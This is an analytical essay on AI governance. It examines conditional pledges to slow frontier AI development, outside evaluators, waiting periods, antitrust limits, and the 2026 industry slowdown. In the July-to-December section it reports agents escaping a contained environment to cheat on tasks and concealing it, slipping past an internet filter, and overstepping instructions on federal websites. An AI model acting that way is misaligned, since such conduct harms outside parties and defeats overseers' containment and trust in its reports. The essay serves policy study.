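Neither promise to delay covers a close race with one careless rival, which is the situation a defector creates. By design, the promise in the second row applies only if every competitor can make the case. If each of four competitors independently has a 90% chance of being able to do so, the chance that all four can is 66%, and with eight competitors it is 43%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. The policy lets Anthropic pause in other cases, and Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but a rival cannot rely on that. Mowshowitz,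 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

How much OpenAI's clause permits depends on the kind of harm. If a defector publishes the weights of a model that helps people build weapons, anyone can use it, so OpenAI's safeguards on a similar model protect few people, and the clause would let OpenAI relax them. With accidents, each additional careless firm adds risk. In the earlier example of nine firms, one careless firm with a 5% annual chance of a catastrophe raised the total risk to 5.8%. A second would raise it to 10.4%, so OpenAI's condition should stop it from relaxing its safeguards too. But OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and it would profit from concluding that the added risk is small.

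As written, these clauses do more to excuse a firm that follows a defector than to deter the defector. Under its clause, OpenAI "could" adjust its safeguards, so a rival cannot be sure it would. The clause also does not provide for restoring the safeguards if the defector returns. A clause would do more to keep the other firms in an agreement if an outside body decided when it applied, more than one departure was needed to trigger it, and it lapsed once the defector came back.

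Conditional pledges can also leave everyone waiting. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. If five developers each made that promise, they could all pause or all continue without breaking it. A start date and someone to count the signatures would settle which happens.

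### Finding out sooner

An agreement can also help members notice a breach sooner. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic has committed to this on its own and has started working with such evaluators.

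Periodic audits are cheaper but slower. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. With yearly audits, if a breach is equally likely to start at any time and the next audit always finds it, the breach goes undetected for six months on average. Incident reports are even slower to expose a careful cheat, because they reveal a breach only after something has gone wrong.

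Employees can spot violations faster than either. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Since July 2026, however, it has only had to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all regularly cleared staff, who still receive lightly redacted versions. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. The change means fewer people can spot a gap between a full report and what the company does.

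More visibility could also make a race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew one another's abilities were sometimes far more likely to cause a disaster than teams that each knew only their own. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to the assumption that the best performer always wins, however small its lead.

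In one model of a two-player race, a lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and the size of the advantage depends on the race's decisiveness, m. In the usual formula for such races, a player that performs better by 0.1 wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1m)), which is 52% when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and almost 100% when m is 100. Players who learn that they are far apart compete less, while players who learn that they are close cut corners. When the race is very decisive, the second effect is larger, so secrecy is safer. At more moderate levels, openness is often safer.

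Secrecy can be dangerous too. Emery and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which continued despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. It did so partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because the player that is behind cuts more corners and each player relies on the other to be careful. Companies that are behind therefore need evaluators at least as much as the leaders do.

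All these models are about knowing a rival's capability, but the parties to an agreement need to know whether a rival has complied. An evaluator could report that a company has followed an approval rule or a waiting period without revealing how capable its unreleased AI system is. This does not work for a limit on capability itself, because a report that a company has reached the threshold also reveals its progress to rivals.

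### A waiting period in law

Evaluators can watch only the companies that let them in, but a law can require every company in the country to admit them. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a US law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and training. The law would require embedded evaluators and stop companies from training or releasing models above set capability levels without matching gains in safety.

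The remaining principle is a speed limit. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, and safety and security work could continue during it. The delay is meant to prevent a loop in which each new model is immediately used to help build its successor, because that loop could speed up faster than people can check it.

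The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself, and attributes the gap to investor pressure and competition. Even a company that supports the rule enough to propose it will follow only a sixth to a quarter of it when acting alone, which is a good argument for a law.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each model generation absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

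The technology investor David Sacks objected in August to any AI regulator, months before Amodei proposed the wait. According to Fortune (2026), he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The lags estimated earlier give that answer some support. Lifland's figure of about two months' delay before AI research is fully automated is shorter than China's likely lag of four to eight months, though the delay would use up a good part of that lag.

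The rule would also be hard to enforce. Nobody outside a company can see which models its researchers use, so enforcement depends on the embedded evaluators. A company might also release its progress in small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. A shared measure of capability would make that harder. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's suggestion to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one test of whether a model has reached a threshold.

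Amodei wants the law to let states set stricter rules and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. This liability matters for restraint because the coding-agent firms had no selfish reason to keep their rule when accidents harmed only outsiders.

### Staying within competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. But some kinds are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without hearing the justification. The classic example is an agreement to limit output, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development looks very much like one.

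Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause:

| Form of the pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another's products |
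| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | Almost none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The voluntary agreements most likely to hold also carry the most legal risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving that make an agreement last are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that it exists. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

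The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. On September 18, 2026, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which includes Musk's xAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules. Much of their case rests on public statements, including endorsements of Amodei's proposals by leaders of the other three companies on the day he published them. So a plaintiff can read even public, conditional pledges as an offer and its acceptance.

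Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw the request as a way to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

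Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from regulators would help. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another preferred guidance because regulators can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000.

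A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Guidance like this does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September case, which subscribers brought. It would reassure companies about prosecutors and might influence judges, but a company that loses a private suit can still owe three times the damage.

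### Five firms and one likely defector

Suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are financially healthy and expect Elm to leave the agreement first, but don't know how short of cash it is. If Elm's monthly discount factor is 0.6, the threat that everyone will follow within a month keeps it in the agreement, but if the factor is 0.3, it leaves anyway. The table shows what each of the other four earns per month in the long run.

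| Agreement | Elm's factor is 0.6 | Elm's factor is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule ends if one firm leaves | Elm stays, $20 million | Elm leaves, $10 million |
| The rule ends if two firms leave | Elm leaves, $15 million | Elm leaves, $15 million |
| A law fines firms that drop the rule | Elm stays, $20 million | Elm stays, $20 million |

Of the two voluntary versions, the stricter one is better for the four firms only if they think there is more than a 50% chance that Elm can be deterred. The looser version also keeps those four careful whatever Elm does. That prevents most of the harm if damage grows with each defector, but much less of it if one careless firm could cause a catastrophe.

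The four could instead pay Elm to stay. Leaving gains Elm $10 million a month and costs each of the others $5 million, so if each paid Elm $2.5 million a month, they would still be better off than if Elm left. But a payment to a rival for holding back its product would be damaging evidence in court, and Dogwood might threaten to leave to get one too. Sharing an automated check good enough to replace human approval would be safer. Elm's agents could then work through the night without giving up the protection.

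A law deters Elm if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught each month exceeds its monthly gain from leaving. That gain is $10 million, or $2 million if Elm has to pay for all the accidents it causes.

| Chance of catching a breach each month | Fine needed | Fine needed with full liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $4 million |

A $100 million fine would not deter a firm that is weeks from running out of cash, because the firm could not pay it. It might be able to pay $4 million. The fine therefore works on the firm most likely to leave only if there are evaluators inside the company and full liability. A regulator with the power to block Elm's product would not need the fine.

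The four should ask for the law. Until they get it, they should choose the version that survives one departure, unless they have good evidence about Elm's finances. Each should sign its own contract with a shared auditor and take legal advice before mentioning the others in public. If Elm were based in Hangzhou, the US might never be able to enforce a fine against it, and the four would permanently have only the voluntary versions to choose from.

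## Applying the procedure to the 2026 slowdown

In the second half of 2026, leaders of four US AI companies publicly backed slower development, and two of those companies delayed some of their work. Meta refused to take part, but it broke no agreement, because no company had signed a limit on the pace of AI. Some press reports concluded that Meta's refusal had ended any hope of a slowdown, which is therefore only partly right.

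### From July to December

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The same month, OpenAI temporarily halted development of its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they had done.

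On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies hour by hour. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote about an hour after the essay appeared that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed early in the afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction that evening. None of them had settled what "slow" would mean. Late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

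China reacted within two days. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese developers kept releasing models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash by September 13.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's, rejected an industry-wide slowdown on September 15. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so companies already have a strong incentive to make models behave. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse assistant over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Huang said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix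 it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

Five days later, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the wider pause began just after a September 25 disclosure about agents that had overstepped their instructions on federal websites. The pause ended on October 1. In the week of the disclosure, President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information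 on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord has four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

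Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in the week of October 13, and Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown. On November 9, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that signed promised to disclose known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and build ways to shut their models down, including during training. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text contains no shared risk limits.

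The published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, with the UK and Japan among the additions. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the Call remains open to new signatories, which may explain most of the difference.

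On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research on better ones. Lotz notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

### Who decided

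There is strong evidence that the developers decided when to train and release their models. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training on their own authority, and Meta needed nobody's consent to continue. The US government could have overruled them, as it had in June with export controls, but chose not to. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing ground to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

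The slowdown barely addressed how freely agents act. OpenAI launched its always-on Dots agents on the day it signed the accord. The September endorsements are therefore not evidence of support for requiring human approval of agents' actions.

### How many could defect

Nobody said how long the slowdown would last or which capabilities it would cover, so there is no single count of the developers that could break it. Nine could break a twelve-month stop. The leaders of four of them had endorsed slower development, but the leaders of Meta and the four Chinese developers had not.

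For a stop of about six weeks, the count is three or four companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google certainly count, and whether Meta does depends on how far it had caught up by October. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that Zuckerberg said the new models had reached the frontier, and that they beat GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding in Meta's own tests. Two outside testing firms also praised them, and one ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. But Meta compared its models with ones its rivals had already released, and OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had delayed in September over safety concerns. So there is good evidence that Meta's lag had shrunk, but only weak evidence that it was under six weeks.

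*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That makes Chinese competition look less urgent than the testers' earlier estimate of four to eight months does. If the testers are right, a stop based on Amodei's figure could last several months longer than US companies could sustain alone.

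### What kind of restraint it was

People who backed the slowdown wanted it for different reasons, and Meta's refusal damaged some of those aims more than others.

| Purpose of slowing down | What remains if Meta carries on at full speed |
|---|---|
| Delay the date when anyone has a dangerous capability | A delay no longer than Meta's lag |
| Reduce the chance that some company loses control of a model | The reduction in risk at the companies that slow down |
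| Give one company time to secure its own next model | All of it |

If Meta is level with the other four US developers, even a six-month stop by all four would not delay the capability. In that case, delaying the capability is close to a weakest-link problem, and this is the purpose Forlini has in mind when she writes that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link.

Amodei gave a different purpose for Anthropic's six weeks. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as their makers intend. Meta cannot take that benefit away. If a thief would otherwise have stolen Anthropic's weights, better security helps regardless of what Meta is training.

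This classification is reasonably secure for Anthropic, which stated its purpose. It is weak for the broader slowdown, because the four leaders endorsed a direction without settling which of these aims came first.

### Who was likeliest to defect

Meta clearly refused, since Zuckerberg said so in September and again in October. It is less certain that an assessor could have predicted this. Meta has advertising income to fall back on and had few agent customers to lose, two of the signs on the checklist. It also planned $145 billion of capital spending on computing in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and needed a successful product to justify the spending.

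In August, however, an assessor might have named Musk first. He had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but was the first rival to endorse Amodei's. The endorsement may have required little of him, because a company behind the leaders gains ground if they slow down, and nobody had asked him to postpone anything. So the checklist offers weak evidence here, with one apparent hit and one apparent miss.

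Zuckerberg may have believed his own argument, which would make his refusal a case of the unilateralist's curse as well as self-interest. The argument works for harm to customers, who can switch to another agent, but it works badly for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not paying OpenAI for the agents that attacked it. Not all of Meta's staff shared his confidence, since its chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, had both signed the July statement. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of his view came from evidence and how much from Meta's interest in continuing.

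### Whether the others followed

Press coverage of Meta's refusal conflated two predictions. The first was that others would speed up in response. A social media user quoted by Forlini wrote that after one defection "everyone else has to accelerate or risk getting passed". The second was that any remaining restraint would be worthless.

The first prediction fits the public record poorly. OpenAI widened its pause ten days after Zuckerberg's refusal and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later. Anthropic announced its delay about seven weeks after Meta released its new models. In a strict weakest-link game, each player's best response is to match the lowest effort, so both companies should have dropped their restraint or never started.

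OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The company found a hole in its containment and stopped until the hole was fixed, which is what Huang recommended in the speech where he rejected a slowdown. Meta's delay of the Muse assistant was similar. A company may do this purely to avoid another scandal, whatever its rivals are doing.

Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident forced it. Amodei had written in the same essay that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", so he was not simply acting on a general belief in pauses. The delay shows that at least one leading developer would give up some time after a close competitor had refused to.

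Neither company's announcements show what it did in private. Rivals can't see each other's training runs, so a developer that quietly sped up in October would look the same from outside as one that didn't. The evidence that the endorsers did not publicly abandon their position is strong, but the evidence that none of them accelerated is weak.

Forlini says Meta's Muse assistant compelled OpenAI to respond with Dots. If so, competitive pressure affected what OpenAI sold but, as far as anyone can see, not when it trained its models.

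### How much the delays slowed the field

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of Anthropic's two measures. Lifland reports that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low.

The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of work and continued its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks running experiments, improving existing models and finding better training methods for the next run.

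The 14-day wait would do more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it may not last that long.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, so it has a reason to describe Anthropic's steps as too little. Its figures also come from a model of future events. But even if the true effect of the six-week delay were five times its estimate, the effect would be 10 to 15 days. OpenAI's pause covered more kinds of work than Anthropic's, but it lasted at most eleven days, and less than a week for everything except the run that had gone wrong.

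Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. That may be fair about Anthropic's commercial position, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but it would be wrong about the world's timetable. And if the researchers really lose only a few days, Anthropic may have given up less than six weeks of its lead.

So the second prediction, about effect, was nearly right in one respect, since the field did not slow enough to give governments time to prepare. Meta's refusal was only part of the reason. Google and xAI do not appear to have announced any comparable delay, though their leaders had endorsed the idea, and one close rival working at full speed is enough to keep the date where it was.

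### What held OpenAI and Anthropic

No agreement held them, and the evidence for that is strong, because neither the accord nor the Paris Call limits the pace of development. The five US developers took part as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader backed a slower pace in September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed the White House accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
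| Signed the Paris Call | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Announced a delay in training | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | None known |

Barrett's work on treaties predicts something like this: an agreement that commits its members to little can attract everyone, while a more demanding one attracts few. Every developer could sign the accord, including the one that had refused to slow down, because it called for audits but did not limit speed. The pattern is suggestive at best, since it is based on four rows and companies may have stayed out of the Paris Call for other reasons, such as the absence of the US government.

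Amodei's explanation is recruitment. He says Anthropic has attracted many staff because of its safety practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, restraint attracts engineers, whereas in the example of the five coding-agent firms, the defector attracted them.

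Mowshowitz doubts that this helps on balance. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety work even if it didn't affect their choice, so rivals may get a false impression of how much it matters. More seriously, a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes the others to go faster. The evidence for the recruitment effect is also weak, since only Amodei's account supports it and more than a thousand employees' signatures in July did not change Meta's policy.

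Investors pushed against restraint, and AI stocks fell in the days after the September endorsements. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better individually by defecting. Altman said OpenAI would put off going public until it could make confident safety decisions, which shielded it from some of that pressure. Anthropic went ahead with its listing and announced its delay anyway.

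### Four readings of the slowdown

Observers disagreed about what the companies were doing. Their interpretations overlap, and a company could have had all four motives at once.

The evidence that Anthropic showed real restraint is mixed. It postponed a model without an incident forcing it to, and it had already let outside evaluators in. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The two to three days count against it, as does its adoption of a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

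**A bid for regulation.** Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they govern. Berkowitz thought that a public show of caution might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Amodei did want legislation, but his proposed law would bind only companies at or near the frontier, leave states free to go further, and keep companies liable for careless harm. A firm trying to shut out small competitors would normally want the opposite. By Sacks's test, Anthropic's delay counts in its favour, though he might reply that a few weeks is a small sacrifice to get a law passed.

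**Publicity.** Another commenter on the same post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. A third commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Sacks had also suggested an "election-season psyop", but Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks after the November 3 midterm elections, too late to affect the vote. A wish to reassure new shareholders doesn't explain the timing any better, since shareholders rarely welcome a delayed product.

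The reading of the slowdown plan as a move against China has the best documentary support, because Amodei stated part of it openly. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the September essay also asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands, act against smugglers, and restrict the remote use of data centres in other countries. Amodei wrote that the lead over China would limit how far democracies could slow down. China's foreign ministry objected (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), and Chinese experts quoted by Qi said that both sides of the American argument wanted to contain China.

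Wanting to stay ahead of China can't by itself explain the six-week delay, because a company with only that motive would not hold back its next model unless it feared that China would steal the weights. Anthropic did give the security of its weights as a main reason, so the safety motive and the China motive are hard to separate even in this case.

The China reading matters most for what comes after a short delay. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year. Liu wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he held back, so he had no choice but to join the race. He also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. One researcher's post is weak evidence about company policy, but his first argument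 is the one American executives make about China.

The third step of Amodei's plan is coordination with China, while the United States keeps its export controls. Any full stop longer than about four to eight months needs Chinese developers to take part, but they have little reason to join a plan that explicitly requires them to stay behind.
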